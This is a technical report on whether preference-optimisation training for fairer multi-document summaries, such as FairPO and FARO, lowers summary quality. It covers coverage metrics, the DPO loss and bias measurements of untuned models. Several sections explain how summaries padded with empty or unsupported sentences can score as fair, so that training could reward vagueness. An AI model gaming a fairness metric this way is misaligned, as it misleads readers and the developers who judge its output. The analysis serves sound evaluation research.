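# Trade-offs between fairness and summary quality when large language models are tuned with preference optimisation

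## Fair summaries, good summaries and preference tuning

Multi-document summarisation means writing one summary of several texts about the same product, event or issue. Online shops use it to condense customer reviews, and researchers also study it on tweets and news articles. The sources often disagree. A fifty-word summary cannot include everything they say, and the language model that writes it can give much more space to one group of authors than to another.

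Preference optimisation is one way to correct this. It trains a model on pairs of texts, one marked as better than the other, so that the model becomes more likely to produce the better kind. In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025) built a version that rewards balanced summaries, called FairPO. (An unrelated method for multi-label classification has the same name.) This report examines whether such training could make summaries less readable, useful or accurate as they become more balanced.

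AI summaries of product reviews can misrepresent how common a complaint is. Amazon began condensing its reviews with AI in August 2023, and by December some sellers were complaining about the summaries. The Star's *Amazon sellers say misleading AI product reviews threaten sales* (2023), a syndicated Bloomberg report, describes a board game with more than 500 ratings and an average of 4.7 stars. Only four reviews could be read as critical of its ease of use, yet that criticism took up about a third of a three-sentence summary. The summary for a backpack with 21,315 ratings left out a proportionally more common complaint, about cheap straps, which more than 900 customers (roughly 4%) had made.

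Later measurements also find distortion but disagree on its direction. In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen (2026) compared the sentiment of AI summaries and the underlying reviews for 905 TripAdvisor hotels on a scale from −1 to 1. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71, and the gap was widest for hotels with mediocre or poor ratings. Their tool, VADER, adds up positive and negative words, so the length of a summary may account for some of that gap. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) gave models one Amazon review at a time. Three of the four models changed the overall sentiment in 14.5% to 16% of summaries and the other in 34.5%, most often from positive to neutral. Such shifts can affect what people buy. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that customers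 were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. This result also concerns single reviews, so the summaries did not have to divide space between groups of authors.

To compare groups, a researcher needs a label for each source document, called the social attribute. In the FairPO study, it is sentiment for Amazon reviews (four or five stars count as positive, three as neutral, one or two as negative), political ideology for tweets in the MITweet dataset, and stance towards a target such as Hillary Clinton for tweets in the SemEval dataset. The label applies to the whole document, so a summary that repeats a long complaint from a four-star review gets credit for covering a positive review.

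Quality is separate from fairness, and the FairPO study divides it into fluency, relevance and factuality. A fluent summary reads well, a relevant one keeps what matters, and a factual one says only what its sources support. The backpack summary could have been fluent and factual and still have left out 900 people. Older work on summarisation mostly scored quality with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. ROUGE is poorly suited to studying fairness and quality together. In *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that human-written reference summaries are often unfair themselves, so a more balanced summary could score lower just because it differs from them. The FairPO datasets contain no reference summaries, and Li and colleagues instead used an LLM judge, a language model that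 picks the better of two summaries.

### Shares of the summary

The earliest fairness notions for text summaries concern how much of the summary each group gets. In *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2019) studied extractive summaries, which consist of items copied from the source. They first checked whether one group wrote worse tweets, which would be a reason to pick fewer of them, and whether the groups held different opinions, since otherwise it would hardly matter whose tweets the summary contained. In their three datasets, the groups wrote tweets of similar textual quality and expressed quite different opinions.

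One of those datasets holds 2,505 tweets by women and 1,532 by men about Claritin, an allergy drug. Under *equal representation*, a summary of 50 tweets should contain 25 from each group. Under *proportional representation*, each group should have the same share of the summary as of the source documents, which here means 31 tweets by women and 19 by men. The two notions require different summaries whenever the groups differ in size. With 25 tweets from each group, a tweet by a man is about 1.6 times as likely to be selected as a tweet by a woman.

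Dash and colleagues also used a looser rule from US employment practice, under which a group suffers "adverse impact" if its selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The LexRank algorithm picked 34 tweets by women and 16 by men, or 1.36% and 1.04% of what each group had written. The ratio is 0.77, so men were under-represented. ClusterRank picked 33 and 17, and its ratio of 0.84 passes. Dash and colleagues declined to recommend any one notion of fairness because different applications may need different ones.

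Language models write abstractive summaries in new sentences, so it isn't possible to simply count whose tweets they contain. Zhang and colleagues instead estimated what share of a summary's content comes from each group, using word matching or neural similarity scores, and called a group under-represented when its share fell below 80% of its share in the sources. In one of their examples, a salon chair had two favourable and two unfavourable reviews, and the summary from GPT-3.5 mentioned a bad smell and doubts about quality but left out that the chair was the wrong colour and had an unstable footrest. Zhang and colleagues allowed for both equal and proportional targets but used the proportional one in their experiments, because a summary is meant to compress its source while keeping the original distribution. *Less Is More?* (2025), a study of language models with some of their parameters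 removed, applied the same proportional target by asking annotators to pick the summary whose ratio of positive to negative opinions was closer to that of the reviews.

Proportional representation is a poor measure of fairness when sources repeat each other, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*. Suppose six of eight hotel reviews praise the view and nothing else, one complains about noise, and one complains about a billing error. A summary with one sentence on each point contains everything the guests wrote. But only a third of the summary is positive, compared with three-quarters of the reviews, so proportional representation would count it as badly skewed. To match the proportions, the model would have to repeat the praise for the view. A writer would more naturally add "most guests" to the first sentence, but a measure that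 only counts shares gives no credit for that.

Li and colleagues instead look at coverage. A summary sentence covers a document if the document implies that sentence. In the hotel case, the sentence about the view covers six reviews, while each complaint covers one. Every guest, happy or not, finds that one sentence in three reflects their review, so the summary is fair by this measure.

A coverage measure may miss the sellers' grievance entirely, because the grievance is about proportion. Suppose that each favourable review of the board game supported one of the summary's other two sentences, and that the four critics supported only the third. Each reviewer would then have one sentence out of three, so coverage would be equal, even though four people out of more than 500 had taken a third of the text. Whether coverage or proportion is the right notion seems to depend on how readers interpret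 a sentence in a summary. If they read it as a sign of how common an opinion is, equal coverage can mislead them unless the model adds a phrase such as "a few buyers".

All of these notions also assume that each document is genuine. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries over-represent fake reviews, because fake reviews resemble each other and so create common themes that the algorithm picks up. A summary could treat positive and negative reviews evenly and still include the views of people who never bought the product.

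### Equal Coverage and Coverage Parity

The FairPO study uses coverage measures for both training and testing. To compute them, Li and colleagues first use GPT-3.5 to split the summary into simple sentences that state one fact each, and they remove duplicates. Without the split, a long compound sentence would count as a single unit however many groups it drew on. They also cut each source document into chunks of at most 100 words. An entailment model, a classifier that estimates the probability that one text implies another, then scores every pair of chunk and summary sentence.

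Let $D$ be a set of documents $d_1, \dots, d_n$, and let $S$ be a summary with sentences $s_1, \dots, s_{|S|}$. The probability that sentence $s_j$ covers document $d_i$ is the highest score among the document's chunks $d_{i,l}$:

$$p(d_i, s_j) = \max_l \, p(d_{i,l}, s_j)$$

Averaging over the sentences gives the document's coverage, and averaging that over all documents gives the overall mean:

$$p(d_i, S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j} p(d_i, s_j), \qquad \bar{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} p(d_i, S)$$

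The difference $c(d_i, S) = p(d_i, S) - \bar{p}$ is positive for a document with more coverage than average and negative for one with less. Equal Coverage (EC) averages these differences within each of the $K$ groups, drops the signs, and averages over the groups:

$$EC(D,S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\,\text{mean of } c(d_i,S) \text{ over documents in group } k\,\right|$$

A lower value is fairer, and zero means every group has the same average coverage. With only two groups, the formula reduces to half the gap between their averages, regardless of group size.

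EC describes one summary. A system could have a moderate EC on every product and favour the negative reviews each time, or it could have the same EC and favour negative reviews on some products and positive ones on others. Coverage Parity (CP) separates these cases. It pools the differences $c(d_i, S)$ for all documents of group $k$ across the whole corpus $G$ into one collection, $C_k$, and only then takes the average and drops the sign:

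$$CP(G) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\,\text{mean of } C_k\,\right|$$

Two small document sets illustrate the contrast. The second mirrors the first, and both have an overall mean of 0.25.

| Document set | Group | Reviews | Average coverage | Difference from overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | 6 | 0.30 | +0.05 |
| 1 | Negative | 2 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| 2 | Positive | 2 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
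| 2 | Negative | 6 | 0.30 | +0.05 |

In set 1 the mean is (6 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.10) / 8 = 0.25, and EC is (0.05 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.10. Set 2 has the same EC. CP pools the positive reviews from both sets. Six of their differences average +0.05 and two average −0.15, so they add up to 0.30 − 0.30 = 0. The negative reviews cancel in the same way, so CP is 0. If the second set had repeated the first, the differences would not have cancelled and CP would have been 0.10.

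The FairPO tables multiply these values by 100, so the example would have an EC of 10 and a CP of 0 there. Llama 3.1 8B, which both studies use, has an EC of 0.081 on Amazon reviews in the coverage paper and 7.95 in the FairPO paper before any fairness training. The small difference after scaling comes from different test samples.

A CP of zero can hide unfairness to the minority sentiment. In the example, the minority does worse in both sets, but CP doesn't detect this because the minority is negative in one set and positive in the other. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in practice, with almost all the models they examined on Amazon reviews tending to favour the dominant sentiment. With Llama 3.1 70B, coverage of positive reviews was 0.077 below average where negative reviews dominated and 0.005 above average where positive reviews dominated.

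This also makes CP sensitive to the mix of test data. Three copies of set 1 and one of set 2 would give a CP of 0.04, while an even mix gives 0, even though the system's treatment of each product has not changed. Li and colleagues therefore sample their test sets so that each group dominates the same number of them. EC and CP are best read together. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) likewise conclude in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, a study of political bias in news summaries, that fairness needs to be evaluated along several dimensions.

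Both measures depend on the accuracy of an entailment model. Li and colleagues could not check that accuracy on reviews or tweets because they knew of no suitable test data. Instead, they recomputed the measures with two other entailment models and compared how each version ranked the language models. The EC rankings agreed closely on Amazon reviews, with correlations from 0.88 to 0.95, but less closely on SemEval tweets, with correlations from 0.47 to 0.58. For CP on MITweet, the ranking from the default entailment model, a version of RoBERTa, had essentially no correlation with the ranking from either alternative (−0.13 and 0.01), so small differences in CP on that dataset deserve little trust. Human judgements of 25 Amazon summaries offer some independent support for EC.

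Adding invented sentences to a summary can also lower its EC. A sentence that no source supports adds nothing to any group's coverage, but it lengthens the summary over which coverage is averaged. If the summary of set 1 gained as many invented sentences as it had true ones, coverage would drop to 0.15 and 0.05, and EC would halve from 0.10 to 0.05, so the summary would score as fairer. An empty remark that expresses no reviewer's opinion has the same effect. A low EC is therefore not evidence of a good summary, and anyone who trains a model to lower it has to measure quality separately.

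### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of two summaries of the same sources, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. People usually do the marking, but for fairness a formula can do it. In the FairPO study, the baseline that this report calls plain DPO samples three summaries of each document set from the model and computes the EC of each. It marks the summary with the lowest EC as chosen and the one with the highest as rejected.

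The older way to learn from such pairs has two stages. Developers train a reward model to predict which text people prefer, and then use reinforcement learning to make the language model score well on it without drifting too far from where it began. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. The objective they started from is the expected reward minus a penalty, $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. Its best solution is known exactly: the ideal model multiplies the reference model's probability for each text by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the text's reward, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Turned around, this equation expresses the reward through the two models:

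$$r(D,S) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(S \mid D)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(S \mid D)} + \beta \log Z(D)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the ideal model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $Z(D)$ is the rescaling factor, which is infeasible to compute because it sums over every possible text. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired choices, the probability that one text is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. $Z(D)$ is the same for both summaries of the same sources, so it cancels.

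What remains is the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a chosen summary $S_c$ and a rejected summary $S_r$, and with $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(S_c \mid D)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(S_c \mid D)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(S_r \mid D)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(S_r \mid D)}$$

averaged over all pairs. The function $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

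The *reference model* is normally a fixed copy of the model from before preference tuning, which in fairness training is the untuned model. Each fraction divides a summary's probability under the current model by its probability under the reference model. At the start of tuning the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and both logarithms are 0. Any language model gives a long summary a tiny probability, and dividing by the reference model's probability removes this effect of length from the comparison.

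The *reward margin* $m$ is the difference between the two log ratios, scaled by $\beta$. As the model shifts probability towards the chosen summary and away from the rejected one, the margin grows and the loss falls. The margin also determines how strongly each pair affects the model's update, because the gradient of the loss contains the factor $\sigma(-m)$. That factor is 0.5 at the start of training, approaches 0 for pairs the model already separates well, and rises towards 1 for pairs it ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

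The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model can move from the reference model. If training has doubled the probability of the chosen summary and halved that of the rejected one, the margin is $2\beta \ln 2$, or about 1.39$\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the factor $\sigma(-m)$ has already fallen from 0.5 to 0.2, so the pair affects training much less than it did at the start. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is still 0.47, and the pair's effect has barely weakened. A small $\beta$ therefore permits a large departure from the reference model. The loss has no separate penalty term; as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the constraint enters implicitly through the reference model.

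This formula does not include fluency, relevance or factuality. When EC alone decides which summary is chosen, training reinforces whatever separates the two summaries, which may include length, vagueness or a factual error as well as balance. The reference model is the only part of the loss that protects the model's other behaviour. The loss also depends only on how the probabilities of the two summaries change relative to each other, so the probability of the chosen summary can fall as long as that of the rejected one falls further. The preference labels do not record the size of the difference in EC, so a pair with values of 0.08 and 0.09 counts as much as a pair with 0.02 and 0.15. FairPO keeps the general scheme but makes its pairs by removing source documents and gives the two summaries separate weights.

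### What "trade-off" can mean

Claims about whether fairness training harms summary quality can refer to several comparisons, and readers can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

The simplest comparison is with the untuned model. It suits someone who already runs a summarisation service and wants to know whether customers will get worse text after the switch. Evaluators generate summaries of the same sources with the model before and after tuning, then ask people or an LLM judge which are better. Li and colleagues tested quality this way in the FairPO study. A good result means that the training as a whole did no visible damage. It cannot show what the fairness objective contributed, because any preference tuning changes a model's style, and a gain in polish from one part of the training could hide a loss from another.

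A developer who has already decided to tune for fairness still has to choose between FairPO and plain DPO. That choice depends partly on whether FairPO's additions reduce quality more than ordinary training on EC-ranked pairs would. The direct test is to compare the two tuned models with each other. Li and colleagues did this for fairness, using human annotators, but for quality they compared each tuned model only with its untuned version. Suppose that judges preferred plain DPO to the untuned model by a net 10 percentage points and FairPO to the untuned model by a net 4. Neither method would have harmed quality, but FairPO's summaries might or might not be worse than plain DPO's, because comparing each model with a third does not establish how the two would compare directly.

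The third sense of "trade-off" is the one economists use. For each level of fairness, a given model and method can reach some best quality, and these points form a frontier. A trade-off exists where the frontier slopes downwards, so that more fairness means lower quality even with the best available training. A single tuned model gives only one point, which is little evidence of the slope. To trace the curve, researchers would have to train several versions, for example with different values of $\beta$ or different mixtures of fairness pairs and quality pairs, and measure the fairness and quality of each.

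An untuned model may well lie below the frontier, where fairness and summary quality can improve together. In that case, the first rounds of fairness training could leave quality unchanged or even raise it, and a comparison with the untuned model would show no trade-off. Further fairness training could still lower quality substantially.

*Fair Summarization* (Bagheri Nezhad, Bandyapadhyay and Agrawal, 2025) combines automatic quality scores with a fairness score in composites such as SUPERT+F and BLANC+F. A composite makes systems easier to rank, but it fixes in advance how much fairness counts relative to quality. If the two count equally, a system that gains five points on one and loses five on the other scores the same as an unchanged system, although a reader who cares mostly about accuracy would not see them as equal. Readers need the separate scores to judge how much of one was lost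 to improve the other.

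## Theoretical reasons for and against a trade-off

A short summary has room for only a few facts, and the facts that most reviewers mention usually come from the largest group. Giving space to a smaller group then means leaving out something that more people said. This is the main theoretical reason to expect fairer summaries to be less relevant, but how much relevance is lost depends on the reviews and on how good the summary was to begin with.

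### Choosing four facts

Suppose six reviewers liked a kettle and two did not. The favourable reviews contain four facts, which six, five, four and three of the reviewers mention. Both critics mention the same two faults. The summary has room for four facts, and the entailment model always gives a probability of 1 when a review states a fact and 0 when it doesn't. A rough measure of relevance is the total number of times reviewers mention the facts in the summary.

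| Facts in the summary | Mentions captured | Coverage of positive reviews | Coverage of negative reviews | EC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four positive | 18 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Three positive, one negative | 17 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Two positive, two negative | 15 | 0.458 | 0.5 | 0.021 |

The most relevant summary includes none of the critics' points. Replacing its least-mentioned fact with a fault loses one mention and halves EC. A second replacement loses two more mentions and lowers EC by slightly less than the first, so the same reduction in EC now requires giving up more than twice as many mentions. The loss grows because a sensible writer gives up the least-mentioned facts first. All three summaries lie on the frontier, because no other choice of four facts captures as many mentions with an equal or lower EC.

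The steepness of the frontier depends on how much the members of each group agree. If all six satisfied buyers had mentioned all four positive facts and the two critics had complained about different things, including both complaints would reduce the count from 24 mentions to 14, a loss of 42% compared with 17% in the table, and EC would still be 0.125. With four reviewers on each side and the same pattern of agreement within both groups, fairness need not reduce the count at all, since the four most-mentioned facts would include two from each group. Fairness should therefore reduce summary quality most where the minority is small and divided.

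Suppose an untuned model reports the positive facts with six, five and three mentions and fills the remaining space with an empty remark. This summary captures 14 mentions and has an EC of 0.29. It is below the frontier because replacing the remark with one of the faults would raise the count to 16 and lower EC to 0.17, making the summary both fairer and more relevant.

Voting theorists study a similar problem. If reviewers are voters and facts are candidates, the summary is an elected committee, and the number of mentions is the total approval its members receive. *Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting with Candidate Qualities* (2026) examines the "welfare-price" of representation, which is the share of the best possible total that a committee must give up to represent groups of voters. In the kettle example, the fairest summary keeps 15 of 18 mentions, or 83%. Under one strict rule, a committee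 of $k$ members can in the worst case keep close to only $1/k$ of the best possible total, which is a quarter for four facts.

A committee of $k$ members can limit the loss by including the $\sqrt{k}$ most popular candidates, which keeps at least $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the best total, whoever fills the other seats. *Completing Priceable Committees* (2023) uses this reasoning in its guarantees. In a summary of four facts, for example, keeping the two most-mentioned facts secures at least half of the mentions that the best four would get. These voting rules don't require equal average coverage, so their worst cases don't apply directly to EC.

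Li and colleagues tried something close to this precaution in their coverage paper. They built summaries from sentences copied out of the reviews, starting with the sentence that covered the most documents and then adding whichever sentences kept EC lowest. On Amazon reviews, average EC was 0.017, compared with 0.081 for Llama 3.1 8B. On another set of Amazon reviews that had reference summaries, the method scored 32.3 on ROUGE-1, while five other extractive systems scored between 29.9 and 33.4 and randomly chosen sentences scored 27.7. Very low EC is therefore compatible with ordinary relevance, at least as far as ROUGE can measure it. The experiment provides no evidence about fluency, since the method only copies sentences.

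### Empty sentences and the EC score

EC could make a trade-off hard to see, because a summary can score well on it while saying almost nothing about the product. Suppose a summary consists only of the sentence "Buyers should think about their own needs." No review implies it, so every review has a coverage of zero, every group has the same average, and EC is 0. By this measure the summary is fairer than the best one in the table, though it conveys nothing about the kettle. The sentence "The product is a kettle" also gives an EC of 0, because every review implies it and every group is therefore completely covered. Requiring a minimum level of coverage would exclude the first sentence but not the second.

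Padding, which lowers EC by diluting coverage, is a milder form of the same problem. Adding four unsupported sentences to the all-positive summary would halve its EC to 0.1875, the same value as after the first honest replacement. When plain DPO picks the summary with the lowest EC out of three, that summary may be as one-sided as the others and only have lower coverage. Average coverage would distinguish the two cases, since it is 0.28 for the padded summary and 0.53 for the honest one.

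Neither the coverage paper nor the FairPO study reports average coverage as a check on EC or tests summaries for vagueness. The human evaluations of fairness have the same weakness as the formula. In the FairPO study, Li and colleagues asked annotators to work out what proportion of the positive opinions and what proportion of the negative opinions each summary mentioned, and to prefer the summary whose two proportions were closer. A summary that mentioned no opinions would do very well. The separate comparisons of relevance would probably expose such a summary, but they might not reveal one empty sentence among three informative ones.

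Two results from the coverage paper suggest that the problem occurs in practice. Li and colleagues found that sentences drawn at random from the sources had fairer EC scores than all thirteen language models on Amazon reviews (0.062, against 0.068 to 0.088) and on SemEval tweets (0.013, against 0.025 to 0.034). This may be partly because random selection does not favour any group. But a random sentence often reflects only the document it came from, so coverage is low for every group and the gaps between groups are also small.

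The entailment model found no source document for about 12% of the summary sentences written by GPT-3.5 and 21% of those written by Llama 2 7B. It may have failed to match some accurate sentences to their sources. Whether or not they are accurate, the unmatched sentences add little to any group's coverage, and a method that selects summaries by EC could come to favour them.

Researchers have tested related measures for this weakness. *Hierarchical Indexing for Retrieval-Augmented Opinion Summarization* (Hosking, Tang and Lapata, 2024) used "The hotel was a building" as the summary of every hotel in a review dataset. It scored 99.9% on SummaC, which uses an entailment model to estimate how well the sources support a summary. *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization* (Malon, 2023) had proposed a measure that counts the reviews consistent with each statement and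 gives no credit for trivial or redundant ones. Hosking and colleagues found that "The rooms are clean and comfortable" still scored 72% on this measure, and they added a penalty for generic statements. The EC procedure removes duplicate sentences but has no such penalty.

*Prompted Opinion Summarization with GPT-3.5* (2022) tests for vagueness more directly, by measuring how strongly the sentences of one summary follow from summaries of other products or services. A sentence that fits many hotels gives a reader little information about any of them. Some of the systems it examined repeatedly summarised their own summaries, which forced them to reconcile disparate opinions, and their output became generic. Fairness training could create similar pressure towards generic output. Applying this test to summaries from before and after FairPO training would show whether it does.

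### Fairness as a constraint on the reward

In plain DPO, fairness affects training only through the choice of preference pairs. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, instead put it into the objective. Their method, FARO, trains a reward model on pairs of answers and penalises it when it predicts people's preferences better for some groups than for others:

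$$\min_{\phi}\ \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ L_{\text{NLL}}(\phi) + \lambda^{\top} C(\phi)$$

Here $\phi$ denotes the reward model's parameters. $L_{\text{NLL}}$ is the usual preference loss, which is low when the model gives the preferred answers higher rewards. $C$ lists how far the model violates each fairness constraint, and $\lambda$ holds a penalty weight for each. Training alternates between adjusting the reward model to reduce the total and increasing the weights of the constraints that the model still violates. This is a Lagrangian method, a standard way to optimise under constraints. The developer chooses how large a gap to tolerate, and the algorithm finds the penalties needed to meet that limit.

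Choi and colleagues consider three constraints. One, demographic parity, requires the average probability that the reward model assigns to the preferred answer to be nearly the same in every group. The other two make similar comparisons within narrower categories, for example among people of the same age.

For DPO, the method adds the same kind of penalty to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_\theta) + \lambda^{\top} C(\pi_\theta), \qquad q_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(m) \mid \text{group } i\right]$$

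As before, $m$ is the reward margin between the chosen and the rejected text. The constraints in $C$ compare $q_i$ across groups, so the tuned model must separate chosen from rejected texts about equally well for each group.

This formulation suggests a trade-off because adding a constraint can never reduce the lowest loss a model can reach on its training data, and usually raises it. But performance on new data can still improve if the constraint stops the model from learning a misleading pattern. In a test on US census data about employment, FARO with demographic parity reduced the gap between groups from 0.037 to 0.007, while accuracy went from 87.7% to 88.9%, a change within the margin of error.

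Choi and colleagues also analyse what happens when a developer tunes a language model on such a reward. They start from the same objective as DPO, with its penalty of $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A larger $\beta$ therefore preserves more of the reference model's abilities, but also more of its biases. Their bound on how much unfairness tuning can add is

$$\Delta(\pi_\beta) \le \Delta(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \sqrt{2\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\beta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

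where $\Delta$ is the largest gap between groups.

The bound is too loose to be much use for summaries. A gap between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, and the square root reaches 1 when the divergence is 0.5, so from there on the inequality holds whatever the model does. The divergence of a whole text is the sum of the divergences at each token (a word or part of a word). A fifty-word summary has perhaps 65 tokens, so an average divergence of 0.008 per token is enough to make the bound uninformative.

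The bound can also fail at smaller divergences when one group is small. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.5 in both of two groups, and tuning raises it to 0.7 only in the group that accounts for 10% of the prompts. The gap grows from 0 to 0.2, but the divergence averaged over all prompts is only about 0.008, so the bound allows a gap of at most 0.13. The bound fails because its proof uses an inequality about the whole population, whereas the fairness measure compares averages within groups.

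A further theorem is meant to show that a model tuned on a FARO reward will be at least as fair as one tuned on an ordinary reward, apart from a small error term. The proof starts from the same ideal model as the derivation of DPO. In that model, larger differences in reward produce larger differences in probability. From this, Choi and colleagues conclude that a smaller fairness gap in the reward must produce a smaller gap in the tuned model.

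That last step does not follow if the reference model already treats the groups differently. Suppose $\beta = 1$, there are two possible answers, and the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.5 in group A and 0.8 in group B. A fair reward with the same margin of $\ln 2$ in both groups doubles the odds in each. The probabilities become 0.67 and 0.89, which leaves a gap of 0.22. An unequal reward, with a margin of $\ln 4$ in group A and 0 in group B, brings both probabilities to 0.8, so the less fair reward produces the fairer model. The proof also omits the gap that the developer has chosen to tolerate. The theorem might hold with a reference model that treats all groups alike, but developers need fairness training mainly when their reference model does not.

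Choi and colleagues also prove that varying $\beta$ and the tolerances traces a Pareto frontier between error and fairness. They show that the frontier contains at least one point, which would be true even if a single model were best on both measures and there were no trade-off. The frontier's slope has to be measured, as researchers have done for review summaries in experiments on polarity calibration, which rewards a model for matching the sentiment of its sources.

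Choi and colleagues found little loss of accuracy in their experiments with FARO. They trained reward models on PRISM, a collection of preference judgements with information about the people who made them, starting from three small language models (Gemma 2 2B, Phi-3 Mini and Qwen 2.5 1.5B). They then tested the reward models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Some of these questions are ambiguous, giving too little information to identify a person, so the correct answer is "unknown". On the ambiguous questions, the demographic parity version of FARO reduced Gemma's bias score from 14.7 to 6.8, while accuracy fell from 63.9% to 63.2%. Across all three models and all three constraints, the largest fall in accuracy on either type of question was 1.9 percentage points, and the largest gain was 4.4.

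On HolisticBias, a set of prompts that mention many kinds of people, Choi and colleagues sampled ten responses per prompt and used the reward model to pick one. They then calculated the ratio of the selected responses' toxicity to that of responses taken directly from the model. For Gemma, this ratio fell from 0.71 without FARO to between 0.19 and 0.46 with it. The improvement was much smaller for the other two models, whose ratios with FARO were between 0.91 and 1.00.

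These benchmark results come from scoring fixed answers or reranking existing responses, and none involve summaries. They therefore cannot show whether a model tuned on the fair reward would write worse text. BBQ also makes a trade-off less likely, because a stereotyped answer to an ambiguous question is both biased and wrong. In the kettle example, by contrast, the one-sided summary is accurate and captures the most mentions.

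### Raters and source authors

FARO also addresses a different kind of fairness. Its groups are attached to the preference judgements, and in the PRISM experiments they describe the raters who made those judgements, so fairness concerns whose preferences the model learns. FairPO instead groups the people who wrote the source documents, so fairness concerns whose opinions appear in the summary. One kind of fairness does not guarantee the other. A summary that leaves out every complaint could please young and old raters equally, and one that covers all reviewers evenly could suit only readers who like a formal style.

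Unequal influence among raters is well documented. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju et al., 2026) simulated 60 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model predicted the choices of the best-served group 15.9 percentage points more accurately than those of the worst-served group. Training separate reward models for clusters of similar judgements reduced this gap to 9.6 points and raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9%. Fairness and accuracy improved together because the single model had been averaging incompatible preferences. The study did not tune a language model.

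MaxMin-RLHF, an earlier method, also trains a separate reward model for each group of raters, then tunes the language model to raise the lowest group's reward. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated an experiment on film reviews in which the majority preferred positive text and the minority preferred concise text. The minority did badly unless it made up about 20% of the raters, because a smaller group provided too few judgements to train its reward model well. Their method learns what the groups have in common from all the data, and it improved win rates by up to 20%. A minority of source authors doesn't face this difficulty in FairPO, because EC is calculated from the documents and doesn't require a reward model to learn the group's preferences.

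In *C2PO*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) report that group-robust preference optimisation, which concentrates training on the groups a model serves worst, reduced bias but lowered general performance from about 77% to 67%. The loss seems to depend heavily on the starting model. After this training, Llama 2 13B answered only 51.9% of BBQ questions correctly, while a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reached 97.8% with less bias. Feng and colleagues say that their own method avoids the trade-off. It scored 97.5% and 99.3% on the same test, but they built its training data partly from BBQ. Their experiments cover question answering and reasoning, so the size of these losses is a poor guide to the effect on summary quality.

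FARO's constraint cannot transfer directly to summarisation, because both summaries in a preference pair draw on positive and negative reviews, so the pair has no single group label. A developer could keep the Lagrangian method but replace the constraint with a limit on EC or CP, and use preference pairs that people had chosen for quality. The penalty weight $\lambda$ would then indicate how much the preference loss would rise if the fairness limit were slightly stricter. The developer would also need to check coverage and vagueness, because the model could otherwise satisfy the limit with empty sentences.

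## Evidence from untuned models and prompting

Untuned models already treat groups unequally, and several studies have measured by how much. Li and colleagues applied EC and CP to thirteen language models from six families, including GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Claude 3. Each model summarised 300 document sets from each of five datasets. Three of these were the Amazon reviews, the MITweet tweets and the SemEval tweets. The other two contain news articles, which Article Bias labels by political ideology and News Stance labels by whether they support or oppose a given claim. The summaries were about 50 words long for reviews and tweets and about 100 for news.

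| Dataset | EC of random sentences | EC of the thirteen models | Most over-represented group (number of models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 0.062 | 0.068–0.088 | Negative (13) |
| MITweet tweets | 0.028 | 0.043–0.048 | Left (13) |
| SemEval tweets | 0.013 | 0.025–0.034 | Supporting the target (13) |
| Article Bias news | 0.078 | 0.078–0.127 | Right (10), centre (3) |
| News Stance news | 0.018 | 0.112–0.142 | Opposing the claim (13) |

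Random sentences scored as fairer than every model on four of the five datasets, and on Article Bias only GPT-3.5 matched them. The random sentences' low coverage probably accounts for part of this, so the comparison makes the models look less fair than they are.

The direction of the bias depended on the type of text. Every model favoured left-leaning tweets, but in news, most models favoured right-leaning articles, and all thirteen covered left-leaning ones least. The models also favoured tweets that supported a target and news articles that opposed a claim.

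The tilt towards negative reviews may come partly from the data. Random sentences also favoured them, with a CP of 0.008, compared with 0.008 to 0.022 for the models. On MITweet, random sentences leaned slightly to the right, so the models' tilt to the left needs another explanation. This leftward tilt is small, with a CP between 0.003 and 0.007, and CP on this dataset depends heavily on the choice of entailment model.

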